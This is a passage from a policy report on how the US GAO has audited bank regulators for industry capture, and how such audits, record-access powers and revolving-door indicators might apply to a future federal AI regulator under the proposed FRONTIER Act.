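There were also no minutes of meetings with the banks, although 67 of the 69 employees said they regularly communicated and met with bank officials during examinations. Thirty-three described a "pre-exit" meeting, where the team discussed its findings with the bank before issuing them, and six said that what they learned there could change the findings. Some staff said bankers occasionally bypassed them and called OCC executives directly, and OCC did not require the executives to record those calls.

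GAO then analyzed 3,622 decisions from 2011 through 2017 about which banks an employee could not work on. Nearly half had no comment explaining them. In 47 cases, ethics officials narrowed the recusal of an employee who had a pension from a bank, and in 32 of those they recorded no reason. Supervisors did not have to check for conflicts when they put together an examination team, because OCC relied on employees to disclose them. The Fed's scheduling software, by contrast, raised an alert automatically.

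OCC asked departing employees about their new jobs, so the auditors had more information than they had at the Fed. From 2015 through 2017, 86 employees leaving for a bank or a related company filled in its questionnaire. Fifty-nine of them had heard of the job through a personal connection or an approach from bank officials. OCC completed 16 reviews of departing employees' work in that period. In one, it noted a possible ethics violation, which led to a referral to the Treasury's inspector general. OCC skipped the review for three people who had worked on matters involving their new employer within the previous year. One of them had taken part in a review of the bank seven months before joining it.

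OCC officially had no appetite for capture, but it tracked the risk with only two indicators: the tone of its press coverage and compliance with the rotation rule. A captured agency could score well on both. OCC's risk office also did not formally analyze the Comptroller's 2017 decision to keep examiners stationed inside the banks, even though OCC had planned to move them out partly to avoid the appearance of capture.

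GAO made nine recommendations. OCC agreed with one, took no position on three and rejected five. It argued that documenting internal deliberations would take time away from examinations without improving them, and that its letters to banks already explained its conclusions. It made a similar argument against recording conversations with bankers, which it considered a normal part of supervision and unrelated to capture. It said old drafts served little purpose and made files harder to search. It saw no need to track informal recommendations, because banks don't have to follow them, and it feared that checking for conflicts would weaken employees' sense of personal responsibility.

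The objection about time has some merit, since writing minutes takes time away from examining banks. But GAO asked for records only of deliberations and conversations that affected important decisions. An outsider would otherwise have only the final letter, which can't show what the team changed before issuing it. The objection to keeping drafts was even weaker, because OCC officials had told the auditors they knew of no extra cost or storage problem.

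### The FDIC: planned checks that left no trace

The FDIC was the main federal supervisor of about 3,300 banks, most of them small. GAO reviewed examination documents for two large banks and eight small ones in the New York and Atlanta regions. It interviewed 44 examiners and managers and read all 26 ethics waivers that the FDIC granted between January 2017 and May 2019. Nineteen of the waivers were for mortgages on employees' own homes.

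Before each examination, the FDIC writes a plan that names the bank's high-risk areas. GAO compared these plans with the final reports, a simple test that any auditor could copy. The examiners' documents included all 20 high-risk areas at the large banks and 41 of 48 at the small banks. The seven missing areas came from two examinations, and according to the paperwork, the team had followed the plan in both. In one, all three missing areas concerned the bank's exposure to changes in market prices and interest rates, and the examiners had raised the bank's rating for that exposure to the highest grade.

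The omissions may have been innocent. The FDIC said its reports concentrate on problems, so examiners could have checked the three areas, found nothing wrong and left them out. GAO concluded only that the documents were ambiguous, and recommended that reviewers record how the team had covered each area.

These reviewers, called case managers, check the examiners' draft, can propose changes to a rating, and follow up on whether the bank has fixed its most serious problems. GAO looked at five such problems that case managers had marked as completed and found no adequate explanation in the tracking system for any of the five decisions. In two cases, the bank had only described what it planned to do. For the other three, the FDIC later found more detail in a different database.

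The FDIC also deleted most workpapers for satisfactory banks after one examination cycle, so nobody could check an examiner's decisions for longer-term patterns. It required a review when a lead examiner left to work for a bank he or she had recently examined, but it had no process for finding out where departing examiners went. It had stopped collecting that information in 1993 because of the burden, and it did not resume when it introduced the review in 2004.

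GAO made four recommendations on these points. The FDIC neither agreed nor disagreed. It noted that GAO's sample could not represent all FDIC examinations, as GAO had acknowledged. It also objected that some of the changes would conflict with its goals of empowering staff and making decisions quickly. GAO replied that case managers already had to do the review in question, and that briefly noting the result would hardly slow them down.

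After the 2020 audit, a bank could still seek influence at the FDIC by befriending its case manager. The FDIC limited how long a lead examiner could stay with one bank but did not rotate case managers. In 2024 GAO recommended that it rotate them as well.

### What became of the 19 recommendations

GAO follows up on its recommendations and publishes the results. By 2026 it had closed 16 of the 19 as implemented, including three of the five that OCC had rejected.

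| Agency | Recommendation | First response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Include capture in the agency-wide risk system | No position | Implemented |
| Fed | Issue common guidance for the large-bank program | No position | Implemented |
| Fed | Monitor whether the Reserve Banks follow the program's policies | No position | Implemented |
| Fed | Streamline conflict-of-interest reviews | No position | Implemented |
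| Fed | Record employees' previous and next employers | No position | Implemented |
| Fed | Assess the ethics program periodically | No position | Implemented |
| OCC | Record deliberations behind important decisions | Disagreed | Implemented |
| OCC | Keep drafts of key documents | Disagreed | Implemented |
| OCC | Record communications with banks that inform decisions | Disagreed | Implemented |
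| OCC | Track informal recommendations | Disagreed | Open |
| OCC | Explain changes to recusals and record waivers separately | No position | Implemented |
| OCC | Check for conflicts when assigning staff | Disagreed | Open |
| OCC | Update instructions for reviewing departing employees' work | Agreed | Implemented |
| OCC | Assess the ethics program periodically | No position | Implemented |
| OCC | Broaden the assessment of capture risk | No position | Implemented |
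| FDIC | Document how examiners covered high-risk areas | No position | Open |
| FDIC | Have senior managers review decisions that a bank has fixed a problem | No position | Implemented |
| FDIC | Keep workpapers beyond one examination cycle | No position | Implemented |
| FDIC | Collect departing examiners' next employers | No position | Implemented |

The three open items may stay open. GAO noted that in 2022 OCC still objected to tracking informal recommendations, and that by October 2024 OCC had delayed a project to add recusal data to its staffing process. According to the web page for GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020), the FDIC said in August 2023 that it would take no further action on documenting high-risk areas.

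GAO also interpreted some of its recommendations generously when it marked them "implemented." It had asked OCC to keep its drafts, but it mainly accepted a new template on which examiners must explain why a proposed notice or violation did not reach the final letter, along with more detailed documentation standards and internal reviews of compliance. GAO closed its recommendations on deliberations and on contacts with banks based on the same changes. The explanation may well be more useful than eight old drafts, but the examiners write it themselves, after the fact.

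GAO was more lenient with the Fed than with OCC. In 2019 it criticized OCC for treating capture only as a risk to its reputation. In 2023 GAO approved a Fed risk system whose statements of acceptable risk do not mention capture, on the ground that capture would fall under reputational risk. GAO was not satisfied with the Fed's system for recording departing employees' next employers until September 2024, almost seven years after the audit, and the system still depends on voluntary answers. The FDIC now also asks departing examiners where they are going, but it said the purpose was to learn why they leave and how to keep them. The answers will reveal little about capture unless someone also uses them to start reviews.

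### Is it enough to test the safeguards?

In the three audits, GAO tested whether safeguards against capture existed and, where it could, whether staff followed them. It did not declare any of the regulators captured. It also did not test whether any bank had received a better decision than it deserved, or whether agencies with more of these safeguards supervise banks more strictly.

A captured agency could pass an audit of this kind. David Beim complained that supervisors at the New York Fed deferred to the banks. Examiners who sincerely share a bank's view of its risks can write a complete and honest record of a lenient decision, then send it to reviewers who hold the same view. That would satisfy most of the controls, and an agency with tough examiners and messy files would do worse. The bank audits were also about lax supervision. GAO said in 2017 that its concern was corrosive capture,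 so the method needs an addition to detect a regulator that protects large firms from new competitors.

Still, GAO was right not to call either agency captured on the evidence it had, which was files from three examinations at OCC and ten banks at the FDIC. To do so, it would have had to show that particular decisions were wrong and that the banks' actions had caused them, and the records that might have shown this were missing. The agencies could have dismissed a verdict of capture as an accusation, but they found it harder to dismiss a finding that the drafts were missing, and they changed many of their practices as a result.

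One weakness of the audits is that GAO did not follow up its best leads. It could have asked an independent specialist to judge whether the FDIC's workpapers justified the higher rating for market risk, or checked whether the next examination found problems in the areas the report had left out. It could also have traced what happened at the two banks whose proposed notices OCC dropped. These steps would have shown whether the decisions with missing records were bad or only poorly documented, though they would not have proved capture either. GAO's questions were about policies and safeguards, so a legislature that wants to know about the decisions themselves should ask for that explicitly.

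### What carries over to AI

GAO has not proposed these controls for an AI regulator, and the adaptations below are inferences from the bank audits. The controls on records transfer best because they work for any agency that makes decisions about companies. They would suit both CAISI and a regulator with legal powers. CAISI can't penalize a developer, but its staff can drop a concern about a model, and the records should show why they did.

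The small number of leading AI developers makes examiner rotation and confidentiality harder. OCC could rotate a lead examiner among 20 large banks, but an AI examiner who rotated among half a dozen developers would soon have worked with all of them. GAO left some of its selection criteria out of the FDIC audit so that readers could not identify the banks. With six companies, almost any detail would identify the company. However, the small number would let an auditor read the file on every major model instead of a sample.

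OCC examiners hired from a bank may not work on that bank for two years. AI experts are also scarce, so under a similar rule, a regulator that hired most of its engineers from a few developers might have no qualified engineer free to review a new model and have to assign someone unqualified. A looser rule might let engineers judge their former colleagues. Former employees may also be biased against their old employer's rivals, which the bank rules on recusal don't address.

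Finally, bank examiners rate the same institution year after year on a standard scale, so an auditor can compare each rating with the last. A new AI regulator would have no such history, and a model it tested a year earlier may already be off the market. That makes it more important to write down the test plan before anyone sees the results.

| Control in the bank audits | Version for an AI regulator | Does it transfer? |
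|---|---|---|
| Explain why a proposed finding was dropped | Explain why staff dropped or softened a concern about a model | Yes |
| Log contacts with firms, including calls to executives | Log the same contacts, plus messages between the regulator's and the developer's engineers | Yes |
| Track informal recommendations | Track safety advice given outside formal decisions | Yes |
| Compare the examination plan with the final report | Fix the test plan in advance and explain every skipped test | Yes |
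| Keep workpapers for several examination cycles | Keep them for a set number of years, filed by model version | Partly: models change too fast for cycles to be a useful measure |
| Have staff outside the examination team review findings | Use reviewers from another team, a university or a national laboratory | Partly: few experts have no ties to a developer |
| Rotate lead examiners every five years | Rotate them after a set number of model reviews | Partly: there are few firms to rotate among |
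| Ban holdings in regulated firms and check for conflicts before assigning staff | Include private shares, unvested stock and stakes in major investors and suppliers | Yes, with a wider definition |
| Recuse new hires from their former employer's cases | Do the same, and require disclosure when they review its rivals | Partly: too few experts for long recusals |
| Impose a cooling-off period and review departing employees' work | Cover staff who work across several developers | Partly: a ban tied to one firm would miss them |
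| Give the agency a clear public mission and train staff to resist pressure | Keep the promotion of AI out of the regulator's mission | Yes, but it is harder inside the Commerce Department |
| Look for long-term patterns in an examiner's decisions | Compare how different teams treat the same test result | No: there is no long series of examinations |
| Publish findings without identifying the firms | Give sensitive details to the committee in a confidential annex | No: there are too few firms to hide a name |

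## Writing the audit mandate and securing access to evidence

GAO can already audit an AI regulator for capture under section 717 of title 31 of the US Code, either at a committee's request or on its own initiative, so Congress doesn't need to pass a new law. GAO used the Comptroller General's own authority to start *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which catalogs the federal government's AI requirements and the bodies that oversee them.

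Requests can lapse, though, because the next committee leader may not renew them and GAO doesn't have to return to a regulator after a single report. A statutory mandate lasts until Congress repeals it. It can also give GAO the right to demand more records, which a committee's letter cannot do.

### Whom to audit, what to ask and by which criteria

Naming a single office in the mandate is risky while Congress is still deciding who the regulator will be. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had the director of CAISI license the verification organizations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). By July, the proposal assigned that job to a new Under Secretary. Rep. Lieu's rival bill, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would require developers to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let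 the department order a slowdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials.

The FRONTIER Act also splits power within the Commerce Department. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before suspending a model but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A developer trying to prevent a suspension would therefore lobby the Secretary, and an audit confined to the Under Secretary's office would miss that lobbying. A safer mandate would define the audited body by what it does and include anyone who can overrule it.

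A good mandate would have GAO examine whether a sample of decisions followed the rules, who gained when they didn't, and what reasons were recorded in the files. "Is the regulator captured?" is a poor question because capture is very hard to prove, and a "no" would reassure people more than the evidence justified. Asking only about safeguards would repeat the main limitation of the bank audits.

The criteria are harder to choose, because some of the standards in the FRONTIER Act are too loose to audit against. The central one is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A captured regulator could defend almost any decision under that test, because to show that it had accepted too little mitigation, an auditor would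 have to put a value on the model's benefits, probably using the developer's own forecasts.

The bill's narrower duties are more useful to an auditor, who can check each one against a file. The Under Secretary would have to review every incident report from a developer and rule on a disputed redaction within 30 days. At least every two years, the office would have to decide whether to raise the size thresholds, and publish its reasons. No such statutory duties apply to CAISI's voluntary testing, so GAO would have to rely on CAISI's written agreements and procedures, along with the internal control standards GAO used for the banks.

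### What GAO would report under section 7

Section 7 is the only part of the FRONTIER Act that requires a recurring GAO audit of the licensing system. Its contents stay close to the subject in its title, "the market for independent verification organizations".

Subsection (a) would require the Comptroller General to report to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within one year of enactment and annually after that. The House Science Committee would not receive the report, although LegiScan shows that the House referred the bill there too.

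GAO's first report would come too early to reveal much. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers would have a year from the first license to retain an IVO, and the IVO would then have up to six months to deliver its first assessment. Even if the office met its deadline and licensed an IVO the same day, the first assessments might not arrive until about two years after enactment. GAO's second report would be due then too, so the third might be the first to draw on a full round of assessments.

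The first of subsection (b)'s three parts would require GAO to count the licensed IVOs, assess their capacity to meet demand, and identify barriers to entry and other factors that affect competition among them. This matters for capture because a regulator with only two IVOs to choose from would find it hard to revoke either one's license. The Under Secretary would know how many applicants had failed, but GAO would have to interview firms to learn why others never applied.

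GAO would then evaluate how independent the IVOs are from the AI industry, "including any factors that threaten such independence". The Under Secretary should already have some of the evidence, because the licensing rules must require IVOs to report their funding and revenue. The third part requires GAO to recommend ways to keep the IVOs independent. GAO could also recommend ways to fix a shortage of IVOs, but the bill doesn't require it to.

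Section 7 does not require GAO to examine whether the Under Secretary's office is independent. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan likewise describes the section as a report on the IVO market and the IVOs' independence. GAO could partly examine the office's independence under the phrase about threats to independence. If the Under Secretary licensed an IVO that depended on a developer for most of its income, that decision would be a threat to independence, and GAO could ask how it was made.

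That argument would be much harder to extend to the rest of the office's work. Raising a threshold could release a developer from its duties altogether. Ignoring an incident report or approving a broad redaction could hide a failure from the public. None of these decisions concerns the independence of an IVO, so a GAO team could comply with section 7 without reviewing any of them. GAO could still do so on its own initiative or at a committee's request, but the annual report might make Congress think the subject was already covered.

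It is unclear whether the November rewrite changes section 7 without the full bill text, which Trahan promised in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) described the rewrite's change on state law but no change to the GAO report. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could reach the floor in December. If the bill expires in January instead, its sponsors could widen section 7 when they reintroduce it.

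### Which records GAO can demand

GAO's main power to obtain evidence comes from section 716 of title 31, which requires federal agencies to give it information about their duties, activities and finances. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can send a written demand to its head, who has 20 days to respond. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the President, the Attorney General, the White House budget director, the agency and Congress. If the agency still hasn't produced the record 20 days after the report, GAO can sue in federal court in Washington.

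However, the President or the budget director can block the lawsuit by certifying that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement, and that disclosing it could substantially impair the government's operations. Internal deliberations include the drafts and staff comments that would show whether a regulator had softened a decision, so GAO's power is weakest for some of the records that a capture audit needs most.

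GAO's power to obtain records proved weak in 2002, when GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of whom his energy task force had met, including people from the energy industry. A federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal. Congress responded in 2017 with a law that expressly authorizes GAO to sue for agency records, but it is still uncertain how far that helps against a White House body. GAO might face the same fight over a White House task force that negotiates with AI companies.

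GAO also cannot use section 716 to get a court order requiring an official to sit for an interview. For GAO's 2025 AI report, officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors, though the science office sent written comments. The auditors were only describing requirements, so they could work from published laws and orders. But in the bank audits, much of the best evidence came from interviews with examiners.

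GAO has less access to private companies' records. It can subpoena them only if another law or the company's own agreement gives it access. Many federal contracts do, but only for records related to the contract. Selling a chatbot to the Army would not by itself require a developer to hand over its safety tests.

GAO could probably still get the most important private records through the regulator. An IVO would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the agency would have the unredacted report. The bill exempts assessments from the Freedom of Information Act, but that law governs requests from the public, not from GAO. A statute blocks GAO from suing for records only if it specifically provides for withholding them from the Comptroller General.

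| Record under the July text | Who would hold it | Could GAO get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's emails, calendars and drafts | The regulator | Yes, unless the President or budget director blocks a lawsuit |
| Developers' incident reports | The regulator | Probably, but a clause limits access to staff with a "need to know" |
| Unredacted IVO assessments | The regulator, the IVO and the developer | Probably, through the regulator |
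| Test data and notes behind an assessment | The IVO and the developer | Only if the regulator has obtained them |
| Annual compliance audits, unredacted | The developer and possibly the regulator | Unclear |
| A developer's internal emails about the regulator | The developer | Only if it agrees |

The test data and notes are the biggest problem. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see them "upon request", but if neither asks, the agency has no record for GAO to inspect. A captured Under Secretary could therefore keep damaging evidence from the auditors by never requesting it. Staff could also read the material at the developer's office and bring nothing back to the agency. Congress could close this gap by giving GAO the same right to request the material.

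The uncertainty about compliance audits comes from two clauses in the bill. One entitles the Under Secretary to the auditor's report with redactions. The other requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. A developer would presumably rely on the first clause and GAO on the second. One more sentence in the bill would settle the matter.

Congress dealt with much of this problem for banks in 1978. It required the bank regulators to open their records to GAO, including examination reports and the workpapers behind them. In exchange, it generally barred GAO staff from revealing the identity of a bank that was still open. The FRONTIER Act's section on GAO has no similar clause.

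People can also bring evidence to an auditor, but the bill does little to help them. In July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. A member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the office "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's, so it could legally leave an engineer's warning unread.

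A congressional committee could fill some of these gaps by subpoenaing a developer and sharing the records with GAO. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that Democrats will gain subpoena power in January. Hendrix and Jackson's tracker already lists plans to investigate Nvidia, Google and other technology companies. But the majority decides whom to subpoena, so this is a poor substitute for a standing right of access.

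### Trade secrets and classified files

Agencies and developers will often object that a record contains trade secrets. Trade secrets justify protecting the record but not withholding it from GAO, whose auditors must keep it as confidential as the agency does and face the same penalties for leaking it.

The terms of access could do more damage than a refusal. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make its compliance auditor read documents on the premises and could restrict note-taking and copying. GAO's auditing standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence" for each finding. An auditor who had seen a damaging test result but could not copy it would have trouble defending a finding based on it if the developer disputed it. GAO could avoid this problem and still protect the developer's secrets by keeping copies in a secure room. It would rarely need the most valuable secret, the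 model weights, because a capture audit relies mostly on correspondence, test reports and records of decisions.

GAO has staff with security clearances, but it can't sue for records about activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. This limit could matter a good deal in AI because the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that set the deadlines under the White House accord, and some tests of advanced models concern weapons and cyberattacks. If the government moved those tests into an intelligence agency, GAO could lose its means of enforcing access. The congressional intelligence committees would then have to do more of the oversight.

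### Whether GAO has the staff and independence for the job

GAO had about 3,500 employees and a budget of about $812 million in 2025. It set up a science and technology team in 2019, and in 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI systems that federal agencies use, with questions about governance, data, performance and monitoring. That framework would help an auditor decide whether a test was well run, but it was not written to find out whether the regulator had favored a developer.

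Most of a capture audit is ordinary audit work, such as comparing drafts and checking dates. The most important part is deciding whether a safety concern that the regulator dropped was serious, and GAO would need specialists for that. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. Like the regulator, GAO competes with AI companies for experts, and it pays on a government scale. It can hire outside advisers, but many will have worked for a developer or hope to.

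GAO's pace also limits how often it can audit. Its 2025 AI report took ten months, from November 2024 to September 2025, although it only described 94 government-wide requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups and did not judge any decision. If GAO had to examine dozens of case files every year, each audit would overlap with the next. A full audit every two years, with a short update in between, seems more realistic.

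Agencies have also been slow to act on GAO's AI recommendations. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on carrying out federal AI requirements. By July 2025, three agencies had implemented four of the recommendations. The bank regulators had a much better record, but over many more years.

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General, the head of GAO, ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, until then the chief operating officer, became acting head. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates for the permanent post, but the President may nominate someone else, and the Senate votes on the nominee. An acting head has the same legal powers as a permanent one, though perhaps less political standing to take an administration to court.

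The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have also challenged GAO directly. In 2025, GAO found that several agencies had illegally withheld money that Congress had appropriated. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, disputed GAO's conclusions and said that the office should not exist. House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, but the final law kept its funding level. GAO also turned away a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting group, saying that GAO is part of the legislative branch.

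These disputes affect access as well as money, because Vought is one of the two officials who can stop GAO from suing to obtain a record. An administration that wanted to protect an AI regulator from scrutiny could lawfully delay the audit, and Congress could not rely on GAO alone to overcome the delay.

### How audit offices abroad have examined regulators

The nearest foreign precedent for a mandate on regulators' independence is an audit that the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, published in 2012. The European Parliament had asked for the audit, which covered conflicts of interest at four EU agencies that deal with aviation, chemicals, food and medicines. The auditors concluded that none managed conflicts adequately. Covering four agencies made it harder for any of them to blame the peculiarities of its industry. A US mandate could likewise compare an AI regulator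 with the FDA or a bank supervisor.

The same auditors had a long dispute with the European Central Bank (ECB) over files on bank supervision. In 2016 they complained that the ECB had withheld much of the evidence they needed. The two institutions signed an agreement on access in 2019, and in 2023 the auditors published a report on the ECB's supervision of credit risk. It found that the ECB had not raised capital requirements in proportion to some lenders' risks. Access to the files made it much easier for the auditors to test the ECB's decisions themselves, which GAO's bank audits did not do, though this was not an audit of capture.

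In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office chooses what to examine and has a statutory right to documents that government departments control, but may not question the merits of policy objectives. The office can still criticize results bluntly. In 2022 it found that the energy regulator, Ofgem, had set a low bar for new suppliers in order to increase competition, which let weakly financed companies into the market. Nearly 30 suppliers failed from mid-2021, and customers had to cover much of the cost. Auditors could similarly show that an AI regulator's licensing was too lax without having to prove why it was lax.

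### An illustrative mandate

The wording below is an illustration and isn't taken from any bill. It gives GAO the power to inspect and report but not to overturn decisions. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give the Comptroller General executive power, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office.

1. *The Comptroller General shall audit each federal office that writes, applies or enforces safety rules for frontier developers or tests their models, and any official who can overrule that office.* This would cover CAISI, the proposed Under Secretary and the Commerce Secretary. It would also cover Homeland Security if Lieu's bill passed, with no need for an amendment.

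2. *Each audit shall examine whether a sample of decisions followed the law and the office's written standards, which private interests gained from any departure, and what explains it.* "Private interests" would include businesses that want AI held back. GAO could answer the first two parts even if it could not establish the third.

3. *Each office shall give the Comptroller General the standards by which it judges models and developers. If it has none, the Comptroller General shall report that to Congress.* An office could otherwise escape criticism by never writing down what it expects. The clause would also reach an unpublished testing framework.

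4. *The Comptroller General may inspect and copy any record that the office holds or has the power to obtain, including unredacted records of developers and verification organizations. No limit on disclosure in this Act applies to the Comptroller General unless it names that officer.* The words "has the power to obtain" would stop a regulator from hiding evidence by not requesting it. Developers would probably fight this clause harder than any other. The second sentence would settle the argument over who has a "need to know".

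5. *The Comptroller General shall protect trade secrets and classified information as strictly as the office must, and shall give the responsible committees a full report whenever the public version leaves out a material fact.* With so few developers, the public version may have to leave out a lot. The committees would at least know what was missing.

6. *The first full audit is due two years after the office first makes a decision about a developer, and another is due every two years after that. In the years between, the Comptroller General shall report any record that the office refused or delayed, and the progress of earlier recommendations.* Starting the clock at the first decision would ensure that GAO had something to audit. Two years is a long time in AI, so committees could still request a faster review of a single decision.

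7. *An employee of the office, a developer or a verification organization may give information to the Comptroller General in confidence, and no employer may punish the employee for it.* An engineer who suspects that the regulator is protecting a developer needs somewhere else to take the evidence. Congress would have to add a penalty for retaliation to make the promise credible.

8. *Congress authorizes separate funds for these audits. Outside experts who work on them shall disclose any financial ties to AI developers, their investors and their competitors.* The funds would let GAO pay for technical help without taking staff from other audits. An authorization does not itself supply money, however, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

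## Measuring staff moves, money and industry contact

An auditor with access to a regulator's records can start by measuring how many of its staff came from AI developers, how much those developers spend on lobbying and how often they meet with the regulator. Each measure could serve as a capture indicator, a fact that is more likely if the regulator is captured than if it isn't. The larger the gap between those two likelihoods, the more useful the indicator. Suppose 70% of the technical staff who leave captured agencies join the industry, compared with 60% of those who leave other agencies. An auditor who finds that 70% of an agency's departing technical staff joined the industry then learns very little about whether it is captured. Every measure therefore needs a comparison group, and few exist in AI.

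### Staff who come from developers or leave for them

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Compare with | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry hires | Posts held by people who worked for a regulated firm in the past five years ÷ all filled posts, counted separately for technical and senior staff | Personnel files, résumés, financial disclosure forms | Other technical regulators; the UK's AI Security Institute | A high share means capture |
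| Departures to industry | Leavers who join a regulated firm ÷ all leavers | Exit forms, ethics files, public career profiles | Leavers with similar skills who handled no company's case | The known share is the true share |
| Gap between decision and move | Days from an official's last decision about a firm to the first job talks with it | Case files, notices of job negotiations | The gap that chance would produce | A short gap shows a reward |
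| Recusals | Recusals that staff observed ÷ recusals that the rules required | Ethics files matched to case assignments | Other teams and other developers | No recusals means no conflicts |

Auditors first have to decide who counts as coming from a regulated firm. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser in the Biden White House, used a little-known law to bring in staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. He and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Auditors who count only developers' former employees would miss ties like these.

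CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has had several leaders in quick succession. Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 after reaching agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Her biography on Concordia's website lists her as Anthropic's head of Beneficial Deployments.

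In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. His replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, according to MeriTalk. Fall resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who heads CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would also serve as acting director.

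Replacing Burns with Fall reduced the share of CAISI's leaders who came from a developer, so the first indicator improved. But if the White House dropped Burns because it disliked Anthropic, his former employer, CAISI became less independent of politics, and Anthropic's competitors may have gained. A low share of industry hires can also mean a regulator has nobody able to check a developer's work. Transformer's sources rate CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, and the center's head of AI safety used to lead model alignment at OpenAI.

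An auditor should always report the share of departing staff who joined regulated firms as a range. If *L* people left, *J* are known to have joined a regulated firm and the next employers of *U* are unknown, the true share lies between *J*/*L* and (*J* + *U*)/*L*. GAO's missing employment data at the Fed produced a range as wide as 40% to 76% in this way. For Kelly, Burns and Fall, the range would be 33% to 100% because only Kelly's next employer is established, and three people are far too few for a percentage to mean much.

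A count of officials who joined AI companies is hard to interpret without the number who went elsewhere. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, launched a tracker that listed 98 senior Biden officials who had joined AI companies. The count later passed 100, including 22 at OpenAI. The tracker doesn't give the number of senior officials who took other paths, and it covers the White House and the whole executive branch, so most of the people listed may never have overseen AI. Many of them would have lost their jobs anyway when the presidency changed hands.

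Some moves are also planned from the start. Fortune (2026) describes the US Tech Force, a federal program to which companies can nominate their own employees. After two years, members can apply for jobs at participating companies, which have promised to consider them. If an AI regulator used such a program, it would have a high departure rate by design. An auditor should count program members separately and check whether any of them worked on a case involving the company that nominated them.

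The gap between a decision and a move is easy to overinterpret in an industry with so few firms. If a regulator makes a decision about each developer every three months, an official who resigns on a random date to join one of them will leave, on average, about six weeks after the last decision about that firm. Auditors should measure the gap from the decision to the first job talks, because an official's incentives change then. Senior federal officials have to notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job, so the date should be on file. Kelly left about five months after her institute announced its agreement with Anthropic, but a new president had just taken office, and her departure date doesn't show when she and the company first discussed a job.

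An office that records no recusals may never have checked for conflicts of interest. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials off matters involving a former employer for a year, but the ban on working on a case in which they have a financial interest has no time limit. An engineer who left a developer five years ago may still own its shares. An auditor would therefore match every case file against staff members' past employers and holdings, and count the cases in which someone should have recused themselves.

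### Whether the revolving door makes regulators softer

Economists have two main theories about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. In one, officials go easy on a firm in the hope that it will hire them. In the other, they are tough because toughness shows their skill and strict, complicated rules make their knowledge more valuable to employers.

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from a study of US patent examiners. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient toward other prospective employers, and the patents they granted were of lower quality. The study provides stronger evidence than a count of departures because it compares how examiners treated future employers with how they treated other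 applicants.

Research on financial regulators mostly suggests that they don't go easy on firms to win jobs in the private sector. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, though some results suggested leniency in a subset of the lawyers. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was more intense, which is hard to explain if banks hired them mainly as a reward for leniency.

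The difference may come from what the future employer wants. A law firm wants someone who can fight the SEC, and an SEC lawyer demonstrates that ability by winning cases. A patent examiner can please a future employer by approving an application, with little risk that anyone will notice. AI regulation would involve both kinds of work. Testers may have good reason to be thorough, because finding a dangerous flaw in a model impresses developers. A manager who decides whether the flaw is serious enough to report is more like the patent examiner. No comparable study of AI regulators exists, so an auditor shouldn't assume that someone who leaves for industry was either lenient or strict as a regulator.

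### Lobbying, fees and access to models

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Compare with | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
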